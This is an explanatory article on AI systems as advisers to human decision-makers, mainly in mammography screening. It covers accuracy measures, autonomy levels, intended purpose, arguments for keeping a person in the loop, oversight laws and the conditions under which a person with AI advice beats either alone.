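# AI as advice to a human decision-maker, and how to check that the system works as intended

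## How an AI system advises a person who decides

Decision support is the use of a computer system's output, such as a score, a flag or a recommendation, as advice to a person with the authority to decide. A radiologist looks at a breast X-ray next to a cancer score, a judge reads a risk category before ruling on bail, and a social worker sees a number beside a report of neglect. Much of this software uses machine learning, meaning that developers fitted it to past cases instead of writing out its rules. Decision support is older than AI, though, and a hand-written points table can serve the same purpose.

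Breast cancer screening is a good place to study how an AI system advises a person who decides. Unlike most other fields, screening programmes can record what the software and the person reading the mammogram each concluded, and also learn some years later which women had cancer.

### One mammogram from image to outcome

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts, normally a set of four images. In many countries, two specialists called readers examine every set. The work is repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which concerns the German programme, describes it as hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. If a reader sees something suspicious, a panel may discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports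 that in one group of 22,673 screens, the panel discussed the cases of about 63 out of every 1,000 women, 31 were recalled and 5 had a cancer detected by screening.

Software can be used at several points in this path. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system as a possible replacement for the second reader in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The software takes the four images and computes a score meant to be higher where cancer is more likely. The score is not a probability, and Kelly and colleagues warn that their model was not calibrated well enough to use it as one. Some products report a score from 1 to 10. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of one such product gave a 10 to 93.5% of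 the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a woman has had a clear result.

To turn a score into a recommendation, someone must choose a threshold, the value above which the software flags the case. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system at two London services, with no influence on the readers' decisions, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers would have recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold without changing the model, and in the following weeks the software flagged 6.7% and 10%.

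What happens after the software flags a case is a separate design choice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which a score above the threshold sent a case to the panel even when both radiologists had cleared it. Kelly and colleagues propose sending disagreements between the human reader and the software to arbitration, a further review that settles them. In both workflows, people decide whether to recall the patient.

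Whether they decided well comes out later. The reference outcome is the best available later evidence of what the right answer was, such as a biopsy or a long period of follow-up. For their main analysis, which used stored images from five screening services, Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer that doctors found within 39 months, long enough to take in the next three-yearly screen. By that standard 2,001 of 115,973 women had cancer, a prevalence (the share of cases in the group) of 1.7%. The published rates give the following counts, approximate in the inner cells:

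| | Cancer within 39 months | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 1,082 | 6,496 | 7,578 |
| Software did not flag | 919 | 107,476 | 108,395 |
| Total | 2,001 | 113,972 | 115,973 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, which was 54.1% (1,082 of 2,001). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, which was 94.3% (107,476 of 113,972). The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and a specificity of 95.2%. The software would therefore have flagged about 200 more cancers than that reader but raised about 1,000 more false alarms, and statistics alone can't settle whether that is a good trade.

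Low prevalence makes such figures easy to misread. A specificity of 94.3% sounds high, yet only 14% of the flags in the table were cancers. For every woman with cancer there were 57 without, so a small error rate among the 57 swamps the correct flags. In general:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a clinic where one woman in ten had cancer, just over half of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The overall percentage correct is an even less useful measure. Software that never flagged anyone would have been correct for 98.3% of the women the real system assessed, while the real system was correct for 93.6%.

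Sensitivity also depends heavily on which cancers count as cases, so a quoted figure means little without that definition. For the same scores on the same images, the system's sensitivity is 91.3% if only cancers found at the original screen count, roughly 73% (calculated from the published counts) if interval cancers are added, and the 54.1% above if cancers found at the next screen are added too. The 91.3% overstates the system's sensitivity because it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed. The 54.1% probably understates it, since some tumours found three years later may not have been visible at the start. A correct flag can also be partly luck, as the software marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged.

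### Who has to approve the action

In the path just described, a woman receives a recall only after a person has decided on it. This is called having a human in the loop, which means that no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as with the safety driver in a self-driving test car. Under full automation, with the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is ready to stop it. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, use "human in the loop" more broadly, for any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into an automated process at strategic points. The narrower sense is simple to test by checking whether anything can happen to the person concerned before somebody has approved it.

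A person can have formal authority over a decision but defer to the system in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's category. The EDPS regards a decision as in effect automated if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. European data protection guidance, quoted in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, takes a similar view of officials who routinely apply automated profiles without any real influence on the result.

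Classifying humans as in, on or out of the loop is also too coarse for software that drafts orders, writes to patients and starts multistep workflows. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a gradient of five levels. The level names in this table come from the article, and the screening examples are only illustrations.

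| Level | Name | What it might look like in breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays a woman's earlier images and her breast density |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software shows a score and a flag, and the reader decides and enters the recall |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the recall letter and the clinic booking, and a reader releases them |
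| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software sends recall letters by itself, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software runs a woman's screening over several years and adjusts the schedule as results arrive |

Liu and Liu draw two boundaries on this scale. The action-enablement boundary lies between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare an action that is ready to carry out. A person must still give explicit, informed authorisation specific to the case. A reader who released forty letters with one click would be unlikely to meet that standard. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, where the system starts to act without anyone approving the individual case at the time, and the human leaves the loop in the narrow sense. The action-enablement boundary is easier to overlook because a person signs off on both sides of it. But at A1 the reader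 has to do something for a recall to happen, while at A2 the system has already prepared the recall, and agreeing may well take less effort than objecting.

The classification applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists received the software's findings as advice, which is A1. The software's score also determined whether one radiologist or two would examine the images. If that routing took effect without anyone approving it case by case, it looks much more like A3, although a radiologist still read every mammogram. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose deliberately combining the two roles in a system that acts alone on some patients and advises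 on others.

Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* describes a similar scale. It separates what a system can do from the authority people have delegated to it, so a very capable system has little authority if a clinician must approve each step. Both scales are proposals, and Liu and Liu ask for independent evaluation of whether different assessors would place the same system on the same level.

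### Writing down what the system is for

To check whether a system works as intended, someone must first write down what it is supposed to do. In medical device regulation, this statement is called the intended purpose, and it covers the task, the population and the conditions for which the manufacturer offers the product. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, asks manufacturers to describe the function (what goes in, what comes out and what the user then does), the patients, the users, and the environment, including the equipment. If the statement does not fully specify the patients, the regulator assumes the widest possible group, and the manufacturer needs evidence for all of them.

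The MHRA gives the example of an invented product that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The first draft of its intended purpose is "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes", with alerts for referral. This is nearly impossible to test because it doesn't specify which patients, what stage of disease, or who receives the alert. The developers had trained the model only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. In the improved version, optometrists trained in the software use it to help identify stage 1 retinopathy in that group, on named scanners, with at least 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity. A trial could show that this claim is false, which is roughly the MHRA's own rule for an acceptable intended purpose.

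A statement can be precise and still go beyond the evidence. In another of the MHRA's examples, a manufacturer offers software to help family doctors spot gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. Its data came from a single centre of excellence, where specialist radiographers had used one type of machine, so the manufacturer did not know how well the software would perform in general practice.

A system's intended purpose also affects a clinic's daily work. The mammography system in the Kelly study excluded women with breast implants and image sets with missing or additional views. A clinic that used it in place of the second reader would still need a human second reader for those women. The manufacturer should also state in the intended purpose where the system sits on the autonomy gradient, since the MHRA counts it as a fault not to say how the output is meant to influence the clinical decision.

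### Three questions about whether it works

Saying that an AI advisory system "works" can mean at least three things: the model is accurate, the person using it is accurate, or the people affected are better off. People often present evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

The table of counts above measures only the model's performance, which researchers can test on stored images without a radiologist. Kelly and colleagues also simulated using the software as second reader. In the simulation, cancer detection rose by 17.7% at services that send every proposed recall to arbitration. But they could only model which cancers would reach arbitration or the assessment clinic. A real panel might dismiss a correct flag, and the woman would then gain nothing from it. They state that the study did not examine how the software changes radiologists' decisions.

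The MASAI trial tested radiologists working with AI, and it shows that better reading does not by itself establish better outcomes for patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The rate of interval cancers, which are tumours that screening failed to catch in time, matters more to the women. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but did not show a decrease.

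Sensitivity can rise clearly without a clear fall in missed cancers, in good part because of how it is calculated. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that screening in MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. Roughly two thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. Extra detection helps a woman if earlier treatment changes the course of her disease, but if the tumour would never have troubled her, it leads to a diagnosis and treatment she did not need.

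Interval cancers are themselves a stand-in for the outcomes patients care about, such as how ill they become and whether they die of the disease. The Gommers analysis counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI support than without it (75 versus 89), but this comparison is only descriptive. MASAI showed a firmer gain for the screening service, whose reading workload fell by 44.2%.

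## Arguments for leaving the decision to a person

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. A screening service could go further and let the software recall or clear women by itself. People who object to that usually make one or more of five arguments. These rest on different premises, so an arrangement that addresses one may not address another.

### People catch the system's errors

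This is probably the most common argument for keeping a human in the loop. It has four premises:

- The system sometimes gives the wrong answer.
- The person would get many of those same cases right.
- The person has time to examine the case itself, and not only the output.
- When the two differ, the person can tell fairly well which of them is wrong.

Software makes errors, but a person may not catch them. Someone can be as accurate as the software and still be useless as a check on it if both fail on the same cases. In the Kelly study, the software missed 45.9% of the cancers that doctors found within 39 months, and the first human reader missed 56.3%. If those misses were unrelated, the reader would have caught 43.7% of the cancers that the software missed, and both would have missed about 26% of all the cancers. If the misses overlapped as much as possible, the reader would have caught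 none of the software's misses, and both would have missed 46%. The actual overlap is probably somewhere in between, since small or faint tumours are hard for anyone to see.

Telling who is wrong is harder still. Suppose the decision is a simple yes or no and the system is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers but also overturns a share *s* of its right ones. Review increases the number of correct decisions only if

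(1 − a) × r > a × s

With a system that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who overturns 5% of the right answers has to correct more than 45% of the wrong ones just to break even. At 98%, overturning a mere 1% of the right answers means that the reviewer must correct 49% of the wrong ones. As the system improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. (The formula treats all errors as equally bad. A screening service that cares much more about missed cancers than about false alarms could reasonably accept fewer correct decisions overall.)

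In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* surveys studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, among other tasks. In these studies, a person and a more accurate system together often did worse than the system alone, although better than the person alone. The article offers three explanations. People who carry legal and ethical responsibility for a decision feel that they ought to contribute to it. People also underestimate the system's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics, and discount advice from a machine that they would accept from a colleague.

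Reviewers' time is also limited. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are not enough of them anyway. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care expects that doctors, who increasingly trust AI, will not check every summary and citation. These are two hospital executives' opinions, not measurements. Still, anyone who argues that people will catch errors by carefully reviewing every output has to explain where the reviewers will come from.

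The best reply is that the system's accuracy, *a*, can change. The developers measured it under test conditions, and it can fall without warning, for instance when a clinic installs a new scanner. At 98% accuracy, a reviewer who overturns 5% of the right answers does more harm than good, even if they correct every wrong one. If accuracy drops to 70%, the same reviewer needs to correct only about 12% of the wrong answers to break even. The In-Mind article does not propose removing people either. It suggests that systems should show their confidence as low, medium or high and describe the kinds of case in which they tend to fail, so that people can intervene where it helps.

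I think this reply works only for a narrower arrangement than the one the argument was meant to defend. It supports having a person who examines selected cases closely and notices when the system starts to go wrong, much more than it supports having a person who approves everything.

### People know things the data omit

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula based on facts such as a professor's age and academic field puts the chance that he will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. We then learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate. The formula may still be sound, since broken legs are too rare for its builders to have included them.

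The argument assumes that the system's inputs omit relevant facts, that the person learns those facts, and that the person then adjusts the prediction by roughly the right amount. Breast screening meets the first condition. The software in the Kelly study used only the four X-ray images, so a woman's score would not change if she told the radiographer about a new lump.

A stronger version of the argument is that statistics about a group give no information about any individual in it. Meehl quotes another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to reason from the fact that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend to the conclusion that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. But the same objection would also apply to a doctor who relies on experience, since the doctor is generalising from earlier patients without writing the numbers down. And anyone who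 has to decide about a hundred such delinquents will make fewer mistakes by using the 80% figure than by ignoring it, unless they know something more about each one. The argument therefore has to rest on what the person knows about the individual beyond the statistic, as it does in the broken-leg case.

The main objection comes from Meehl himself. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule such as a formula or points table combines them and always gives the same answer for the same facts. He reviewed about twenty studies and found that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the experts.

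Later evidence mostly supports him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The experts did relatively worse when they also had material from a clinical interview. This is a problem for the argument, because an interview is where one would expect to learn what the data omit.

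Extra information can make a judgment worse, partly because experts see too many broken legs, as Meehl later explained with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. Suppose, as an invented example, that a formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and that ten cases out of 1,000 contain a real broken leg, which makes the formula wrong. The formula alone gets 792 cases right. An expert who departs from it in exactly those ten cases raises the total to 802. But if the expert also sees exceptions in 90 ordinary cases, departing from the formula there fixes 18 errors and spoils 72 right answers. The total falls to 748, which is worse than the formula alone, even though the expert found every broken leg.

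Most of the studies compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone, so they do not directly measure decision support, in which the expert sees the formula's answer and sometimes departs from it. The studies also often found the two roughly equal in accuracy, and in those cases the formula's advantage was in cost and consistency.

A defender can also argue that a broken leg differs from a hunch because other people can verify it, its effect on the outcome is nearly certain, and it is rare enough that the developers had a good reason to leave it out. Someone who overrode the system only for facts like that would improve on it. "This family gives me a bad feeling" does not meet these criteria, even if the feeling is sometimes right.

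The person's job could instead be to gather information. People are good at this, for example when hearing about the lump or asking why a family missed its appointments, but they are worse at weighing many facts together. A social worker could therefore record a new fact and let the rule combine it with the others. This works when the fact comes up often enough for developers to estimate how much it matters. When it is a new kind of fact, somebody still has to be able to stop the decision, so the argument for leaving the decision to a person still applies, but only to a small share of cases.

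### Someone must answer for the decision

The third argument would apply even if the software never needed correcting. When a decision does serious harm, somebody should have to explain it, put things right where possible, and face consequences if they were careless. Software can do none of this. Whoever makes a decision is the natural one to answer for it, so the decision-maker should be a person.

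However, it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming this person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

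One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

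Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", which pointed to the operators. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had built a control room that gave the operators the wrong information. The managers and designers, like the operators, had some control over the accident.

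A doctor with an AI adviser makes the decision, unlike the nuclear plant's operators, who were watching a system that mostly ran itself. But the doctor can be less free than they appear, as in an example from Toro-Tobon (2026), *Clinician in the loop*, an article in the *BMJ*. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, and if the software was right, the patient comes to harm. The doctor has full authority, but rejecting the flag is much harder than accepting it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

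In two experiments from 2026, participants judged a hospital after an adverse event, which the researchers define as an unintended injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. One experiment varied whether the error came from an AI system, a human doctor or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was. Choi, Kim and colleagues published the experiments as *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, and Cambridge Judge Business School describes them in *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*.

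The other experiment compared three ways for a doctor and an AI system to work together:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Performs the main task | Provides limited oversight |
| Sequential | Produces an output first | Reviews it or builds on it |
| Interactive | Contributes to the doctor's assessment | Makes an independent assessment and integrates the AI's input |

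Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to say they would complain, when the arrangement was interactive.

These experiments measure blame, so they should not be cited as evidence that a doctor's involvement protects patients. The researchers suggest that hospitals could benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. But a hospital that only described its workflow more favourably could reduce complaints without preventing any errors. If some of the blame shifted from the hospital to the doctor, the doctor would become the crumple zone that Elish describes.

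These points are compatible with the claim that someone should answer for a harmful decision, but they show that responsibility should follow control. Somebody chose the product, set the threshold and decided how many cases each reader would review in an hour. A hospital can answer for those choices and can pay compensation, which an individual doctor often can't. When responsibility is spread across an organisation, nobody may end up holding it. Requiring a signature on each case at least gives one person a reason to take care, but naming a responsible manager would also address this worry. The argument shows that every system needs people who answer for it, but not that a person must approve each case.

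### People affected deserve reasons and a hearing

Another argument concerns the person affected by the decision, such as a defendant, patient or parent. A court or agency that does something serious to someone owes them notice, reasons and a chance to reply. A reply is worthless unless whoever receives it can understand it and change the result. Software with fixed inputs cannot take in a reply that does not fit them, so on this argument a person has to decide.

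Legal scholars disagree about when a decision should be left to a person. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes several of their positions. Danielle Citron warned that people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice and no meaningful opportunity to inspect or challenge them. Reuben Binns argued that justice to individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. Aziz Huq, however, doubted that a general right to a human decision would be wise.

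One objection is that a human appeal would satisfy all the premises. The software could decide and give its reasons, and a person with the power to reverse the decision could then hear anyone who objected. A human decision at the start may provide less than an appeal would. For example, a judge who adopts a risk category without saying why gives the defendant no reasons. Appeals also direct scarce human time to the cases that someone disputes.

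But an appeal comes after the decision, so it can't undo some harms, such as a week wrongly spent in jail. People also need to know that something has gone wrong, and a woman whom the software wrongly clears of cancer has no reason to appeal. Even those who know may lack the time, money or confidence to object. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, one in ten of them appeals, and reviewers correct 90% of the refusals appealed, 910 wrong refusals still stand.

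In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) asks whether the person subject to a decision keeps enough room to understand, question and influence it. Ji thinks this matters more than whether the judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgment, which is the focus of most writing on human oversight. Appeals usually begin only after someone has fixed what the system measures. If an agency has defined need as predicted cost, a claimant can show that the agency got her predicted cost wrong, but she may have no way to argue that cost is a bad measure of need. Ji's argument is philosophical and has no experiment behind it, but adding a human decision-maker would not solve this problem, because the caseworker usually has to use the same definition.

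The argument seems to require a human decision beforehand if the harm is hard to undo, as when an agency removes a child from her parents, or if the important facts are likely to come out only in conversation. In other cases an appeal is enough, provided people can actually use it and the reviewer can change the outcome. The section on human-centric AI covers what the law currently guarantees.

### Decisions weigh values as well as predict

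One argument for leaving the decision to a person is that it requires a value judgment as well as a prediction. In cancer screening, even a perfect estimate of a woman's chance of having cancer does not settle how bad a missed tumour is compared with a needless recall. Past data cannot settle this either, because it is a judgment about what matters. On this view, someone with the standing to make that judgment has to make it, so a person should take the decision.

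The first two claims are clearly right. Each extra cancer that the software in the Kelly study found came with about five extra false alarms, which is acceptable only if finding one cancer matters more than avoiding those false alarms. But a screening programme could decide once how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm and apply the answer to everybody, so the claims don't show that a radiologist must make that judgement again for each woman.

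The mathematics is simple. Let *p* be the probability that a woman has cancer, *m* the cost of missing it, and *c* the cost of recalling a woman who is healthy. Recalling her is the better choice when the expected cost of not doing so is higher:

p × m > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c / (c + m)

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the programme should recall every woman whose probability is above 1/51, or about 2%. Once the programme has agreed on the ratio, the threshold follows. (This requires a real probability, so a service that had only an uncalibrated score would first have to work out how scores relate to the actual frequency of cancer.)

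Setting the weights as policy lets the public see the ratio and argue about it. It also makes the ratio the same for everyone, whereas if twenty radiologists each apply a private ratio, whether a woman is recalled depends partly on who is working that day.

The reply is that some weights can't be fixed in advance. Green draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called judges, police officers, teachers and social workers "street-level bureaucrats" because they apply public policy to particular people. They are supposed to treat everyone alike by following rules and to respond to each person's circumstances, but doing more of one means doing less of the other. The policies they apply often have vague or conflicting goals. A child welfare agency has to protect children and keep families together, and legislators seldom say how much of one to give up for the other. On this view, officials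 use discretion to balance these demands in each case.

Some apparent differences in values are differences in information, as in the broken-leg argument. If a social worker leaves a child at home because a grandmother has moved in, she has learned a new fact about the child's safety but values safety as much as before. Two women with the same probability of cancer do differ in values if one dreads a missed tumour and the other dreads an unnecessary biopsy. Perhaps their cases should be decided differently, but that is a reason to ask the women, and it gives the radiologist no special authority to choose for them.

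The argument for leaving the decision to a person depends on whether the right weights for competing goals vary between cases for reasons nobody could list beforehand. In breast screening they probably vary little, apart from the women's own preferences, so a policy can largely settle them. In child welfare the goals conflict more deeply, and a single ratio would hide the conflict more than resolve it. Even there, a policy can limit how much officials differ in the balance they strike.

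### Laws and policies that require a person

Legislators have often accepted some of these arguments and written human oversight into law. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. They are 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows public agencies to use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

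Green makes two criticisms of these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, which the section on how people follow and misjudge AI advice discusses. Second, the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that is inaccurate or unsuited to the task. If the rules allow the algorithm on condition that an official makes the final decision, the agency can point to the official instead of defending the algorithm. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green calls the result a false sense of security.

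His remedy is to move the scrutiny earlier. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. A human decision-maker would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

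The reasoning is persuasive, since a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none if it leads people to relax other checks. It is harder to establish how often this happens. A survey of policies shows what they require, but it can't show that agencies would have rejected their faulty algorithms without those policies. Green's proposal also depends on well-informed public review, and the public may be no better than a caseworker at spotting a flawed model. The proposal does, however, put the burden of proof on the agency.

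Similar criticism has appeared in medicine. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an article by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each AI recommendation and use it safely. A viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, goes further. Its summary, reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), describes the human in the loop "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection".

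Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, and that harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can escape a single, supposedly neutral reviewer. They also argue that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the software's output. In many poorer countries, doctors with enormous numbers of patients can't check every output, so a safety plan that assumes they will may increase the risk.

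Even careful clinicians can miss inequity in an AI system's errors. Suppose a system misses 10% of cancers in one group of women and 20% in another. A radiologist who examines one case at a time will never see that difference, because seeing it requires comparing results from many cases. The viewpoint therefore proposes that communities should govern these systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones, and that liability should move from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy them. Clinicians would stay involved and use the AI's output as one input to their deliberation. The viewpoint argues for these measures but reports no new trial, so it does not show that they would work better.

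### What each argument asks of the person

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports a list by Davy van de Sande and colleagues of what a person in the loop needs if their role is to be more than symbolic: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. This list best fits the argument that a person can catch the system's errors. The other arguments call for different things. For example, a radiologist who is well placed to catch errors may have no standing to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found.

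| Argument | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | The case itself, and where the system tends to fail | Enough to examine the case and not only the output | Makes different errors from the system, and can judge which of the two is wrong | To override the system | Not essential |
| Knowing what the data omit | Facts that the system did not receive | Enough to gather and verify them | Can tell a broken leg from a hunch | To override, or to add the fact to the inputs | Not essential |
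| Answering for the decision | What the system does and how the organisation chose it | Enough to make a decision of one's own | Can explain and defend the decision | Real control over the outcome | Essential, and in proportion to control |
| Giving reasons and a hearing | The grounds for the decision and the affected person's reply | Enough to listen, before any harm that is hard to undo | Can understand the reply and judge its merits | To change the result | To the person affected |
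| Weighing values | What is at stake, and what the affected person wants | Enough to ask, or to debate a policy | Sound judgment about competing goals | A mandate to set the weights | To the public, or to the patient |

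## When a person with AI advice does better than either alone

Complementarity means that a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Many studies use a weaker standard, augmentation, which only requires the person to do better with the advice than without it. A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge for one of the reasons in the previous section can reasonably settle for augmentation. But someone who says that people and AI are "better together" is claiming complementarity, because otherwise one of the two alone would decide at least as accurately.

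### Who is right in a thousand cases

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each give a yes-or-no answer on the same 1,000 cases, neither having seen the other's answer, and the truth comes out later. These counts are invented:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

With only two possible answers, the radiologist and the system agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The other 250 cases are disagreement cases, in which the person's own judgment and the system's output lead to different decisions. If the radiologist never changes an answer that the system agrees with, advice can change the result only in those 250 cases.

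Let *a* now be the share of the 150 cases in which the radiologist adopts the AI's right answer, and *b* the share of the 100 in which the radiologist keeps their own right answer. The number of correct decisions is then

700 + 150a + 100b

The AI alone gets 850 right, so the pair does better only if

b > 1.5 × (1 − a)

To do better than the AI alone, a radiologist who adopts 70% of the AI's right answers therefore has to keep more than 45% of their own right answers. If they keep 40%, the pair gets 845 cases right, five fewer than the AI alone. If they keep 60%, it gets 865. Both results are well above the 800 the radiologist gets alone, so a study that never tested the AI by itself would report a success either way.

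To do better than the AI, the radiologist must follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and by a wide enough margin. Following it more often overall is not enough. If the radiologist can't tell which answer is right and follows the AI in a fixed share of the disagreements, then b = 1 − a and the total is 800 + 50a. The most this can reach is 850, the AI's own total, and only if the radiologist always follows the AI.

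The two accuracy figures also don't settle how much there is to gain. Here the radiologist is still right in 800 cases and the AI in 850, but they tend to fail on the same ones:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

A radiologist who settled every disagreement correctly would now get only 870 cases right, down from 950. To beat the AI, a radiologist now needs *b* > 3.5 × (1 − *a*). For someone who adopts 70% of the AI's right answers, *b* would have to exceed 1.05, which is impossible. Even a radiologist who kept all of their own right answers would need to adopt more than 71% of the AI's.

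A hospital that wants to know whether pairing will help therefore needs to compare the two case by case.

### The general condition, and seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this result. For each case they record whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. If the person never departs from a shared answer, complementarity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

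- Human correction: the person keeps their own answer against the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.
- Algorithmic correction: the person switches to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

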